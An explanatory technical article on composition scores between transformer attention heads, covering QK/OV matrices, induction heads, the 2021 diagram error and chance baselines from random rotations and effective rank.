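# Composition scores between attention heads and how to calibrate them

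## How attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

A composition score estimates how strongly one attention head in a transformer uses the output of an earlier one, and it is computed from the model's weights. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models, and attention heads are the components that move information from one place in a text to another. Even GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard test model, has 144 heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals what algorithm it carries out. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers, which contain only attention, but its description of a single head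 applies to GPT-2 small with minor changes.

### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position in the text. This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has the same dimension, d = 768, at every layer.

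The model has 12 layers. Each consists of an attention layer with 12 heads and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the stream. If x is the state that arrives at an attention layer and h₁(x), …, h₁₂(x) are the outputs of its heads, the state afterwards is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and the MLP adds its own output in the same way. By the time the last attention layer reads the stream, the vector at each position is the sum of the original embedding, the outputs of 132 heads and the outputs of 11 MLPs.

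The attention heads in a layer run independently, and each adds its own term to the layer's output. Textbook presentations tend to make this hard to see because they join the results of the 12 heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and show that multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same output.

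The sum is what makes a score for a pair of heads possible at all. A head reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of the matrix applied to each term. One can therefore isolate the part of a later head's input that comes from one particular earlier head. The number of layers between the two makes no difference to this, because a term stays in the stream unless some later component adds its negative. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and MLP neurons do exactly that.)

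### The four weight matrices of a head

Each head has four weight matrices. In GPT-2 small the head dimension is 64, so the shapes are as follows.

| Matrix | Shape (rows × columns) | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 64 × 768 | a query, from the stream at the current position |
| W_K | 64 × 768 | a key, from the stream at each position the head can attend to |
| W_V | 64 × 768 | a value, from the stream at each position the head can attend to |
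| W_O | 768 × 64 | the head's output, from a weighted average of values |

The head first computes how much the current position i attends to itself and to each earlier position. For each of these positions j, it takes the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j and divides it by 8, the square root of the head dimension. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights A_ij that add up to one. The table of all these weights is the head's attention pattern.

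The head then averages the values W_V x_j using the weights A_ij, multiplies the resulting 64 numbers by W_O, and adds the 768 numbers this produces to the residual stream at position i. GPT-2 small also adds constant bias terms. Elhage and colleagues leave these out because a model without biases can do the same computation as one with them if one dimension of the stream is fixed at one.

In practice, the x in these formulas has already passed through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Elhage and colleagues also omit this step from their formulas, because everything in it except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

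### The QK and OV matrices

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Written out, the dot product of query and key is

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j,

so the attention pattern depends on the weights only through W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix. The output of the head at position i is likewise the average of (W_O W_V) x_j with weights A_ij, and W_O W_V is the OV matrix. Both are 768 × 768. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves once it attends there.

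These products are preferable to the four separate matrices because different choices of the separate matrices can produce the same model behavior. If we replace W_K by R W_K and W_Q by (R⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q, where R is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, the queries and keys change, but R cancels in the product and the model behaves exactly as before. The entries of W_Q therefore depend partly on which of these equivalent choices training happened to reach, while the QK matrix is the same for all of them. The same argument applies to W_V and W_O and their product.

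Notation varies between papers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) writes the QK matrix as W_Q W_Kᵀ because its W_Q has 768 rows and 64 columns. Much published code treats the stream as row vectors instead of column vectors, which also reverses the order of multiplication. These conventions describe the same head, but anyone who copies a formula from one source into code from another has to check the transposes.

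The QK and OV matrices are large but have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can span. In the OV matrix, W_V first reduces the input vector to 64 numbers, and the output is then a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, so the rank is at most 64. The same argument applies to the QK matrix, with W_K doing the reducing. At least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions therefore have no effect on the head's values. The same is true of its keys and its queries, though the dimensions may be different for each.

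Two heads can thus easily fail to interact, because one can write to 64 dimensions while the other reads from a different 64. But the 12 heads of a single layer have 12 × 64 = 768 output dimensions, which would fill the stream exactly, and all 144 heads together have 9,216. Some earlier and later heads must therefore overlap, so overlap alone is weak evidence that two heads cooperate.

### Three ways to read an earlier head

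From here on, the writer is the earlier head, which adds its output to the residual stream, and the reader is the later head, which may use that output. The reader multiplies the stream by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so the writer's output can affect the reader's queries, keys and values.

In Q-composition, the writer's output at the current position becomes part of the reader's query and changes which keys the query matches. In K-composition, the writer's output at another position, usually an earlier one, becomes part of the key there and changes how much the reader attends to that position. In V-composition, the writer's output becomes part of the value that the reader moves to the current position, without changing the attention pattern.

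Elhage and colleagues treat V-composition as different in nature from Q- and K-composition. A V-composed pair of heads moves information in two steps, so it behaves like one additional head, which they call a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information forward by two positions. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, because one head's output changes where another attends.

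The standard example is K-composition in an induction head. Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains the name "Marie Curie" and, some sentences later, "Marie" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, that attends from each position to the token just before it.

1. At the position of "Curie", the previous-token head attends to "Marie" and writes information about "Marie" into the stream. The vector at "Curie" now contains, besides the word itself, a record of the word before it.
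2. At the second "Marie", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its key at "Curie" comes from the record that the previous-token head left there. Query and key match, so the induction head attends to "Curie".
3. Through its OV matrix, the induction head copies "Curie" to the current position in a form that raises the probability of "Curie" as the next token.

Without the first step, a head matching on "Marie" would attend only to the earlier "Marie", and copying from there would predict the wrong word. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that induction heads formed in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models, which have no earlier head to supply the keys.

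*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a second way to get this behaviour, through the query instead of K-composition. The earlier head is a duplicate-token head, which at the second "Marie" attends to the first one and writes that token's position into the residual stream. The induction head uses this position as its query and finds the token that follows. This only works if the residual stream contains position information, as it does in GPT-2 small. Two models could therefore complete the same pattern with heads that compose differently, so seeing that a head does induction is not enough to tell which earlier head it reads from or how.

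Partly for that reason, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by behaviour rather than by mechanism. They give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. A head qualifies if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and its output raises the probability of that token. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on what it has learned about which words usually go together.

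Heads that pass tests of this sort can strongly affect a model's predictions. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, picked at random, had little or no effect. This is good evidence about the induction heads, but it does not identify the heads that feed them, which composition scores are meant to help do.

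### Measuring a matrix: Frobenius norm and singular values

The weights that connect the two heads are a product of two matrices. One is the writer's OV matrix. The other is the reader's QK matrix if the writer's output enters through the queries or keys, or the reader's OV matrix if it enters through the values. The composition score measures the size of this product relative to the sizes of the two matrices, so it requires a definition of matrix size.

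The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix M with first row (6, 8) and second row (−4, 3) has squared entries 36, 64, 16 and 9. These add up to 125, so its Frobenius norm is √125, or about 11.2.

That number gives the overall size and no information about direction. The singular value decomposition supplies the rest. It splits any matrix into a set of input directions at right angles to each other, an equal number of output directions, also at right angles, and one stretching factor for each pair. These factors are the singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down, and the directions are the singular vectors. For M the decomposition comes out in round numbers:

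- the input direction (0.6, 0.8) goes to (10, 0), so σ₁ = 10 and the output direction is (1, 0);
- the input direction (−0.8, 0.6) goes to (0, 5), so σ₂ = 5 and the output direction is (0, 1).

The squared singular values, 100 and 25, again add up to 125, because the Frobenius norm of any matrix equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The first direction accounts for 80% of the squared norm of M, though its stretching factor is only twice the second direction's.

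If the second row of M is changed to (0, 0), the input direction (0.6, 0.8) still comes out ten times as long, but (−0.8, 0.6) gives zero. The matrix now has rank 1, and any part of the input along the second direction is lost. Similarly, a QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values, so it sends at least 704 input directions to zero. If the reader's matrix sends every output direction of the writer to zero, the product of their matrices is zero and the reader receives nothing from that writer by that route. The product is large when the writer writes most strongly in the directions to which the reader responds most strongly.

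### Why use the weights alone

An alternative to inspecting the weights is to run the model and measure what its heads do. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then have one of them give something away. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the person who gets it. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a sentence with other names, let the change reach only chosen later components, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right name dropped. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Such experiments show how a head affects the model's answer, which inspecting the weights cannot. But they show this only for the sentences tested, which here came from 15 templates, and they miss any connection the model doesn't use on those sentences.

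The weights are the same for every text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that analysing weights can reveal global properties of a model without any particular input. Researchers don't have to guess beforehand which behaviour to look for or write prompts that trigger it. The calculation also takes so little compute that they can score every pair of heads in different layers. GPT-2 small has 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer and 144 ways to pick one head from each, which makes 9,504 pairs, and each can be scored for queries, keys and values without running the model.

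## The composition score and how it is computed

The reading head multiplies its matrices by a sum that includes the writing head's output. Expanding the multiplication gives one matrix product for each of the three kinds of composition. The composition score is the Frobenius norm of such a product divided by the norms of its two factors. Yamagiwa and colleagues give the derivation for two heads, without layer normalisation or MLPs. It needs only the single-head formulas from the previous section.

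### Substituting the writer's output

W_QK is a head's QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_OV is its OV matrix, W_O W_V. Primed matrices, such as W′_QK, belong to the reader, and unprimed ones belong to the writer.

Let x_i be the residual stream at position i when it reaches the writer. The writer averages the stream over the positions it attends to, which gives x̄_i = Σ_k A_ik x_k, and adds o_i = W_OV x̄_i to the stream. (Strictly, the head averages values and not stream vectors, but the order makes no difference because multiplying by W_V is linear.) If nothing else writes in between, the reader's input at position i is x_i + o_i. The reader's attention score for positions i and j, meaning the dot product of query and key before the division by 8 and the softmax, is then

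(x_i + o_i)ᵀ W′_QK (x_j + o_j).

Multiplying this out gives four terms.

| Where the writer's output enters | Term |
|---|---|
| nowhere | x_iᵀ W′_QK x_j |
| the query only | x̄_iᵀ (W_OVᵀ W′_QK) x_j |
| the key only | x_iᵀ (W′_QK W_OV) x̄_j |
| both query and key | x̄_iᵀ (W_OVᵀ W′_QK W_OV) x̄_j |

Other heads and MLPs that write to the stream add further terms but leave these four as they are.

For K-composition, the product is W′_QK W_OV, the reader's matrix times the writer's. For Q-composition, the order is reversed, giving W_OVᵀ W′_QK, because W′_QK takes the query on its left and the key on its right. Transposing this product gives (W′_QK)ᵀ W_OV, which puts the reader's matrix first again. Since (W′_QK)ᵀ equals W′_Kᵀ W′_Q, the matrix that acts directly on the writer's output is now W′_Q. Transposing the whole product only rearranges its entries, so the Frobenius norm stays the same.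 If the code omits the transpose on W′_QK, it computes the K-composition product again and reports every K-composition score a second time as a Q-composition score.

V-composition concerns the reader's output instead of its attention scores. The reader averages W′_OV (x_j + o_j) with its own attention weights A′_ij, and the part that comes from the writer is

Σ_j A′_ij (W′_OV W_OV) x̄_j,

so the product is W′_OV W_OV.

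None of the three products contains an attention pattern, so a large product means only that the reader would respond strongly to the writer's output at a position where it reads that output. It does not show that the writer attends to anything useful, or that the reader attends to the positions where the writer's output matters. The three products also leave out the term in which earlier heads supply both the query and the key, so no composition score measures that term directly.

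### The three ratios

Elhage and colleagues score a pair of heads with these ratios:

- Q-composition: ‖(W′_QK)ᵀ W_OV‖_F / (‖W′_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)
- K-composition: ‖W′_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W′_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)
- V-composition: ‖W′_OV W_OV‖_F / (‖W′_OV‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)

Suppose the reader's matrix is the 2 × 2 matrix from the previous section, with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) and norm √125, or about 11.2. Let the writer's matrix have columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). It has norm 1 and writes only along (0.6, 0.8), which the reader stretches tenfold. The product therefore has norm 10, and the score is 10/11.2, or about 0.89. If the writer writes along (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the reader stretches its output only fivefold, and the score falls to about 0.45.

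TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, treats the stream as row vectors, so the matrix products in these formulas appear in reverse order. The OV matrix in *transformer_lens.components* is W_V W_O. With W_Q W_Kᵀ as the QK matrix, the Q-composition product is W_OV W′_QK and the K-composition product is W_OV (W′_QK)ᵀ, so only K-composition needs a transpose. The function all_composition_scores in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* returns the scores for all pairs of heads at once. For GPT-2 small, that is a 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 array in which only the entries with the writer in an earlier layer are meaningful.

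### Range and invariance

The score can't be negative, because norms are not. It also can't exceed 1. Call the reader's matrix R and the writer's matrix W, whichever kind of composition is at issue. Each entry of RW is the dot product of a row r_i of R with a column w_j of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a dot product is at most the product of the two squared lengths. Summing over all rows and columns gives

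‖RW‖_F² = Σ_ij (r_i · w_j)² ≤ Σ_ij ‖r_i‖² ‖w_j‖² = ‖R‖_F² ‖W‖_F².

The score is 0 when R maps every output of W to zero. A score of 1 requires every nonzero row of R to be parallel to every nonzero column of W, which is only possible if both matrices have rank 1.

Attention heads normally have a much higher rank than that. Suppose a writer in GPT-2 small writes equally strongly in 64 directions, and a reader responds equally strongly to those 64 directions and no others. If all the nonzero singular values are 1, both matrices and their product have norm √64 = 8, so the score is only 8/(8 × 8) = 0.125 despite the close match. A score far below 1 therefore doesn't mean that two heads are unconnected.

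Dividing by the norms makes the score independent of overall scale, since doubling every entry of W doubles both the numerator and the denominator. This matters because the norms vary a good deal within a model. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the norms of the QK matrices are large in the first layer and shrink with depth, while those of the OV matrices grow. Without the division, a ranking of head pairs would partly reflect which layers the heads are in.

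They also found that V-composition scores tend to be lower for pairs with a larger denominator (rank correlation −0.386), and argue that large norms can suppress the score. But rescaling a head leaves all its scores unchanged, so the correlation must come from something else that varies with the norm, such as depth or how a head spreads its norm over different directions.

Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, also leaves the scores unchanged. Stretching it generally changes them. If we multiply the writer's output by an invertible matrix S and the reader's input by S⁻¹, the product RW stays the same, but the norms of R and W generally change. The score therefore changes even though the connection between the heads is the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues count this among the score's weaknesses.

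### What the Frobenius norm averages over

So far the Frobenius norm is just a convenient measure of size. It also has an interpretation in terms of inputs, which Yamagiwa and colleagues set out. Suppose x is a random vector whose entries each have a mean square of 1 and are uncorrelated, so that the average of x xᵀ is the identity matrix. Such inputs favour no direction. For any matrix A, the average squared length of the output is then

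E‖Ax‖² = trace(AᵀA E[x xᵀ]) = trace(AᵀA) = ‖A‖_F²,

where E stands for the average and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Frobenius norm is thus the root-mean-square length of the output for inputs spread equally in all directions.

The 2 × 2 example makes this easy to check. The inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) meet the condition if they are equally likely. The matrix sends (1, 1) to (14, −1), with squared length 197, and (1, −1) to (−2, −7), with squared length 53. The other two inputs are the negatives of these, so their outputs have the same squared lengths. The average squared length is therefore (197 + 53)/2 = 125, the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix.

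For V-composition, the numerator is therefore the typical length of the output when an input passes through the writer's OV matrix and then the reader's. For Q- and K-composition, the output is a single number, the contribution yᵀPx to an attention score, where P is the product matrix. If x and y are independent and both spread equally over all directions, the mean square of yᵀPx is again ‖P‖_F². In all three cases, the numerator is a typical size for the writer's effect on the reader, assuming that all input directions are equally common. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that this assumption is not true of the vectors in real transformers.

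### Computing the score with small matrices

The formulas involve products of 768 × 768 matrices, but nobody needs to build these. Take K-composition, where the product is

P = W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_O W_V.

Multiplying the two middle factors first gives M = W′_K W_O, which is only 64 × 64. M is the one factor that combines weights from both heads. It converts the writer's 64-dimensional averaged value into a contribution to the reader's 64-dimensional key.

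The squared Frobenius norm of P is the trace of P Pᵀ, which is

trace(W′_Qᵀ M W_V W_Vᵀ Mᵀ W′_Q).

A trace stays the same if one takes the last factor of the product and puts it at the front. Doing this with W′_Q gives

‖P‖_F² = trace(W′_Q W′_Qᵀ M W_V W_Vᵀ Mᵀ).

This can be grouped as a product of four 64 × 64 matrices: W′_Q W′_Qᵀ, M, W_V W_Vᵀ and Mᵀ. The other two kinds of composition work the same way.

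| Composition | M | Squared norm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Q | W′_Q W_O | trace(W′_K W′_Kᵀ M W_V W_Vᵀ Mᵀ) |
| K | W′_K W_O | trace(W′_Q W′_Qᵀ M W_V W_Vᵀ Mᵀ) |
| V | W′_V W_O | trace(W′_Oᵀ W′_O M W_V W_Vᵀ Mᵀ) |

The denominator also takes little compute, for the same reason. The squared norm of a QK matrix is trace(W_Q W_Qᵀ W_K W_Kᵀ), and that of an OV matrix is trace(W_Oᵀ W_O W_V W_Vᵀ). The eigenvalues of the small matrix (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ) are the squared nonzero singular values of the QK matrix. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) use this small matrix for a different purpose, deciding from the weights alone which heads need access to all of a long text. They estimate that for Qwen2.5-7B (d = 3,584, head dimension 128), this takes less than a thousandth of the operations that the full matrix would.

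In GPT-2 small, multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices takes about 453 million multiplications. Computing M takes 3.1 million, and the remaining steps take about half a million more. Matrices such as W_V W_Vᵀ depend on only one head, so they can be computed once and reused for every pair. Each score then takes roughly 120 times fewer multiplications. A full analysis of the model needs 28,512 scores, three for each of the 9,504 pairs.

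### The two-layer result of 2021

Elhage and colleagues used the score to look for structure in one of their two-layer attention-only models. They computed Q-, K- and V-composition between every first-layer head and every second-layer head, subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shapes would give, and drew the results as a diagram with lines between the heads.

The published diagram showed no significant Q- or V-composition. The only significant K-composition ran from a single first-layer head to a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads were induction heads. Most of the other heads seemed to take no part in composition, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that these act more or less independently, as heads in a one-layer model do.

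They also tested the case for induction in two ways beyond the diagram. First, they ran the model on random token sequences repeated three times, and the heads behaved as induction heads should. Second, they looked at the eigenvalues of the matrices involved. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses, and a negative eigenvalue means a reversal. The composition score can't detect a change of sign because it uses norms, which have no sign. Replacing P by −P leaves the score the same, but a reader that favoured a matching token would now avoid it. The induction mechanism needs a match to raise attention, so the matrix that compares the current token with the token before the attended position should have mainly positive eigenvalues. So should the matrix that takes an attended token to its effect on the predictions, since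 the head has to copy the token.

Elhage and colleagues found that both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads. Because they had selected the heads by their K-composition, they considered whether this result was circular. They answered that a large K-composition gives no reason to expect a positive matrix, which seems right.

They also checked V-composition without using the score. They froze the model's attention patterns, removed every path that runs through two heads in succession, and found that the predictions became only slightly worse.

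### The error and what it measured instead

The diagram was wrong. In a correction added to the paper's page, Chris Olah, one of its authors, traces the error to a library the team wrote to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The library saved work by cyclically reordering products, which means moving a factor from one end to the other. This is valid for computing a trace, as the calculation with M shows, and for computing eigenvalues. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* includes the short proof for eigenvalues: if BAv = kv, then AB(Av) = A(BAv) = k(Av), so k is an eigenvalue of AB as well. But the Frobenius norm depends on the singular values, which reordering can change. Olah suspects that whoever wrote the code applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values.

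Two small matrices show the difference. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then AB has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), while every entry of BA is zero. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, as they must, but ‖AB‖_F = 1 and ‖BA‖_F = 0.

The calculation with M is safe from this problem because it moves a factor within the trace of P Pᵀ, which already equals the squared norm. The library moved a factor within P itself and took the norm afterwards. For K-composition it therefore computed one of these two quantities in place of ‖W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_O W_V‖_F:

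- ‖W′_K W_O W_V W′_Qᵀ‖_F
- ‖W_V W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_O‖_F

Both contain the matrix W′_K W_O, which links the writer's output to the reader's keys and belongs in the score. They also contain W_V W′_Qᵀ, which isn't in the correct product. This matrix compares the directions the writer takes its values from with those the reader takes its queries from. The result is therefore large only if the writer's output reaches the reader's keys and the writer also picks up the same kind of information that the reader uses for its query.

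An induction head and its previous-token head meet both conditions. In the "Marie Curie" example, the induction head's keys contain what the previous-token head wrote. The previous-token head starts from the identity of the first "Marie", and the induction head starts from the identity of the second. Olah attributes the clean diagram to the accidental measure responding very strongly to this arrangement and filtering out other kinds of composition.

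The matrices A and B show how that filtering can happen. If AB were the product for K-composition, it would contribute yᵀABx = y₁x₂ to the attention score, where y comes from the query side and x from the key side. The reading head would be matching the first coordinate of y against the second coordinate of x. This is real composition, and the correct norm counts it in full, but the reordered product BA is zero. Reordering can also increase a norm, as it does when the original product is BA, so the accidental measure was not simply a stricter version of the intended one.

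The error affected only this diagram. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, so the account of how induction heads get their keys still holds. The corrected version also shows more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one.

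A head like this could help an induction head match more than one token. Elhage and colleagues had already described other two-layer models with a head that attends slightly further back, and suggested this use for it. If one earlier head supplies the query with the token before the current one, and another supplies the key with the token two places before the attended position, the induction head can check that those two tokens also match. This would be useful in a text that mentions both "Marie Curie" and "Marie Antoinette". This mechanism belongs to the term in which earlier heads supply both the query and the key, so the pairwise scores can show that each of the two heads connects to the induction head, but not that the model uses them together.

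## What score chance alone would give

Whether a composition score of 0.05 is high or low depends on what two unrelated heads would score. Elhage and colleagues estimated this by averaging the scores of random matrices with the same shapes as the heads' weights, and they subtracted that average in their two-layer diagram. They also note, in a parenthesis, that most heads compose much less than random matrices do. This is surprising, because one would expect unrelated heads to score about as much as random matrices.

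The heads in a model normally all have the same shapes, so subtracting the average lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of the pairs. The average also doesn't show how far a random pair's score can stray from it. A short calculation gives both the average and the spread. The spread depends on how evenly each head uses its singular directions, which the shapes alone don't determine.

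### The average under random rotation

The random-rotation baseline is the set of scores that two heads from a trained model get when many random rotations of the residual stream, with every orientation equally likely, are applied to the writer's output directions but not to the reader's input directions. Each rotation preserves both heads' singular values and internal structure, but makes any match between the heads accidental.

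Three sets of numbers determine the score. Let p_i be the share of the reader's squared norm that belongs to its i-th singular direction, which is σ_i² divided by the sum of all the reader's squared singular values. Let q_j be the same for the writer's j-th direction. Finally, let c_ij be the cosine of the angle between the i-th direction the reader reads and the j-th direction the writer writes. Yamagiwa and colleagues insert the singular value decompositions into the definition of the score and obtain, in this notation,

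score² = Σ_ij p_i q_j c_ij².

The weights p_i q_j add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. In the 2 × 2 example from the previous section, the reader had shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the writer wrote only along the reader's first direction. The formula gives a squared score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the score of 0.89 found there.

After a random rotation, each of the writer's directions is a random unit vector. Its squared cosines with any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. Since the rotation favours none of these directions, each squared cosine is 1/d on average. A weighted average of quantities that all have mean 1/d also has mean 1/d, so

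E[score²] = 1/d.

This result does not depend on the singular values and is exact for any pair of heads. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, the root-mean-square score is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036. Multiplying the squared score by d expresses it as a multiple of chance. By this measure, a score of 0.05 is 1.9 times chance in GPT-2 small but 9 times chance in Qwen2.5-7B, where d = 3,584, so raw scores from models of different widths are not comparable.

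### The spread and the effective rank

Two heads that each use a single direction depend on one cosine, which can easily come out large or small. Two heads that each use 64 directions equally average over 4,096 squared cosines, and the luck mostly cancels out. The effective rank measures where a head lies between these extremes:

r = (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴ = 1 / Σ p_i².

A matrix with 64 equal singular values has an effective rank of 64, and a matrix with only one nonzero singular value has an effective rank of 1. The 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 10 and 5 has an effective rank of 125²/(100² + 25²), or about 1.5, although its ordinary rank is 2.

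To get the variance of the squared score, we need the variance of one squared cosine and the covariances between different ones. For a random unit vector, the mean fourth power of a cosine is 3/(d(d+2)), so the variance of a squared cosine is

v = 3/(d(d+2)) − 1/d² = 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2)).

The covariances follow from the squared cosines c_ij² adding up to 1 along each row and each column when their table is extended to d rows and d columns. If one entry is larger than average, the other d − 1 entries in its row must together be smaller by the same amount. Two entries in the same row therefore have covariance −v/(d−1), and so do two entries in the same column. The same argument, applied again, gives v/(d−1)² for two entries that share neither a row nor a column.

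The variance of the squared score is the sum of all these terms, each multiplied by its weights. Write r_A for the reader's effective rank and r_B for the writer's. The pairs of entries that coincide have total weight 1/(r_A r_B), those that share only a row have (1/r_A)(1 − 1/r_B), and so on. The sum then splits into one factor for each head:

Var(score²) = v × [1/r_A − (1 − 1/r_A)/(d−1)] × [1/r_B − (1 − 1/r_B)/(d−1)].

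Inserting v and simplifying gives

Var(score²) = 2 (1/r_A − 1/d)(1/r_B − 1/d) / ((d−1)(d+2)).

We can easily check the formula on a writer matrix with d equal singular values, which has effective rank d. This matrix is a rotation times a constant, so the score is 1/√d however the matrix is turned, and the formula correctly gives a variance of zero.

A less trivial check is the case that Yamagiwa and colleagues worked out. They compare random subspaces using the projection kernel, a measure of overlap that ignores singular values. If both heads have m equal singular values, the kernel is m² times the squared score. Multiplying the mean above by m² and the variance by m⁴, with both effective ranks equal to m, gives

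mean m²/d and variance 2m²(d−m)²/(d²(d−1)(d+2)),

which are exactly their formulas. They arrived at these by a different route, adding up the fourth moments of the entries of a random orthogonal matrix. They also simulated 100,000 pairs of random subspaces with GPT-2 small's dimensions, and a normal distribution with this mean and variance fitted the results well. The general formula extends theirs to heads with unequal singular values.

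Yamagiwa and colleagues also give an intuition for why the mean is m²/d. If red balls go into 64 of 768 boxes at random, and blue balls go into 64 of the same 768 boxes, again at random, each box has a (64/768)² chance of getting both colours. On average, 64²/768 boxes, or about 5.3, contain both. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces have the same average overlap.

### How unusual a score of 0.05 is

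How far a score of 0.05 stands out from chance depends heavily on the heads' effective rank, which can be anywhere from 1 to 64 in GPT-2 small. The square of this score is 0.0025, which is 0.0012 above the chance average of 0.0013. The table compares this excess with the spread, for pairs in which both heads have the same effective rank and all their nonzero singular values are equal.

| Effective rank of both heads | Standard deviation of score² | Excess in standard deviations | Random pairs that reach 0.05 |
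|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000026 | 45 | practically none |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 2.6 | about 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.65 | about 17% |

At rank 1, the score is the absolute value of one cosine. In 768 dimensions, this cosine is close to normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. A score of 0.05 or more requires a cosine at least 1.39 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance about 17% of the time.

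In the row for rank 4, the true share of scores at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean is more than three times the share for a normal distribution, which is about 0.4%. Squared scores can't be negative but can be many times their average, so their distribution has a long upper tail when the effective ranks are low. P-values from a normal distribution will therefore make too many pairs look significant among the heads with low effective rank, so it is safer to simulate the rotations.

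For effective ranks well below d, the standard deviation of the squared score is roughly its mean times √(2/(r_A r_B)), so only the product of the two effective ranks matters. A head of effective rank 1 paired with one of effective rank 64 gives about the same standard deviation as two heads of effective rank 8. In both cases, a score of 0.05 is about 5 standard deviations above the mean.

The number of standard deviations measures how unlikely a score is to arise by chance, not how strongly two heads are connected. All three rows of the table have the same score, so the writer has the same typical effect on the reader in each, relative to the norms of the two matrices, but chance could produce that score more easily in some rows than in others. A pair with high effective rank can be extremely significant with a score barely above 0.036.

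### Why most heads might score below random

Elhage and colleagues do not explain their remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices. These results suggest a possible explanation, but what follows is inference.

Low effective rank could explain why most trained heads score below the random average, even if they don't overlap less than chance would give. Random matrices have a much higher effective rank. If W_O and W_V have independent normal entries and GPT-2 small's dimensions, their product has an effective rank of about 55. Scores between such products hardly vary, with an average of 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.0004. For two heads of effective rank 1 with random directions, the root-mean-square score is also 0.036, but a minority of high scores raises it well above the median of 0.024. In this case, 68% of pairs score below 0.036, and 38% score below half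 of it.

However, this effect fades quickly as the effective rank rises. At an effective rank of 4 with equal singular values, the median is already 0.035, and 55% of pairs fall below 0.036. A high effective rank in just one head of the pair is enough to make the effect fade, because the spread depends on the product of the two effective ranks. Low effective rank can thus explain why more than half of the pairs score below random, but it can explain why they score "much" below random only if most heads on both sides are close to rank 1.

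Another explanation is that training turns heads away from each other. If an earlier head's output isn't useful to a later head, it only disturbs the later head's queries, keys or values, and training could reduce the disturbance by making the two heads use different directions in the residual stream. The layout of the residual stream could have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings, and the unembedding vectors that turn the final stream into predictions, are each concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, and that some of these dimensions are used by only one of the two. A first-layer head that mainly writes to the unembedding's dimensions would then have little effect on a second-layer head that mainly reads from the embeddings' dimensions.

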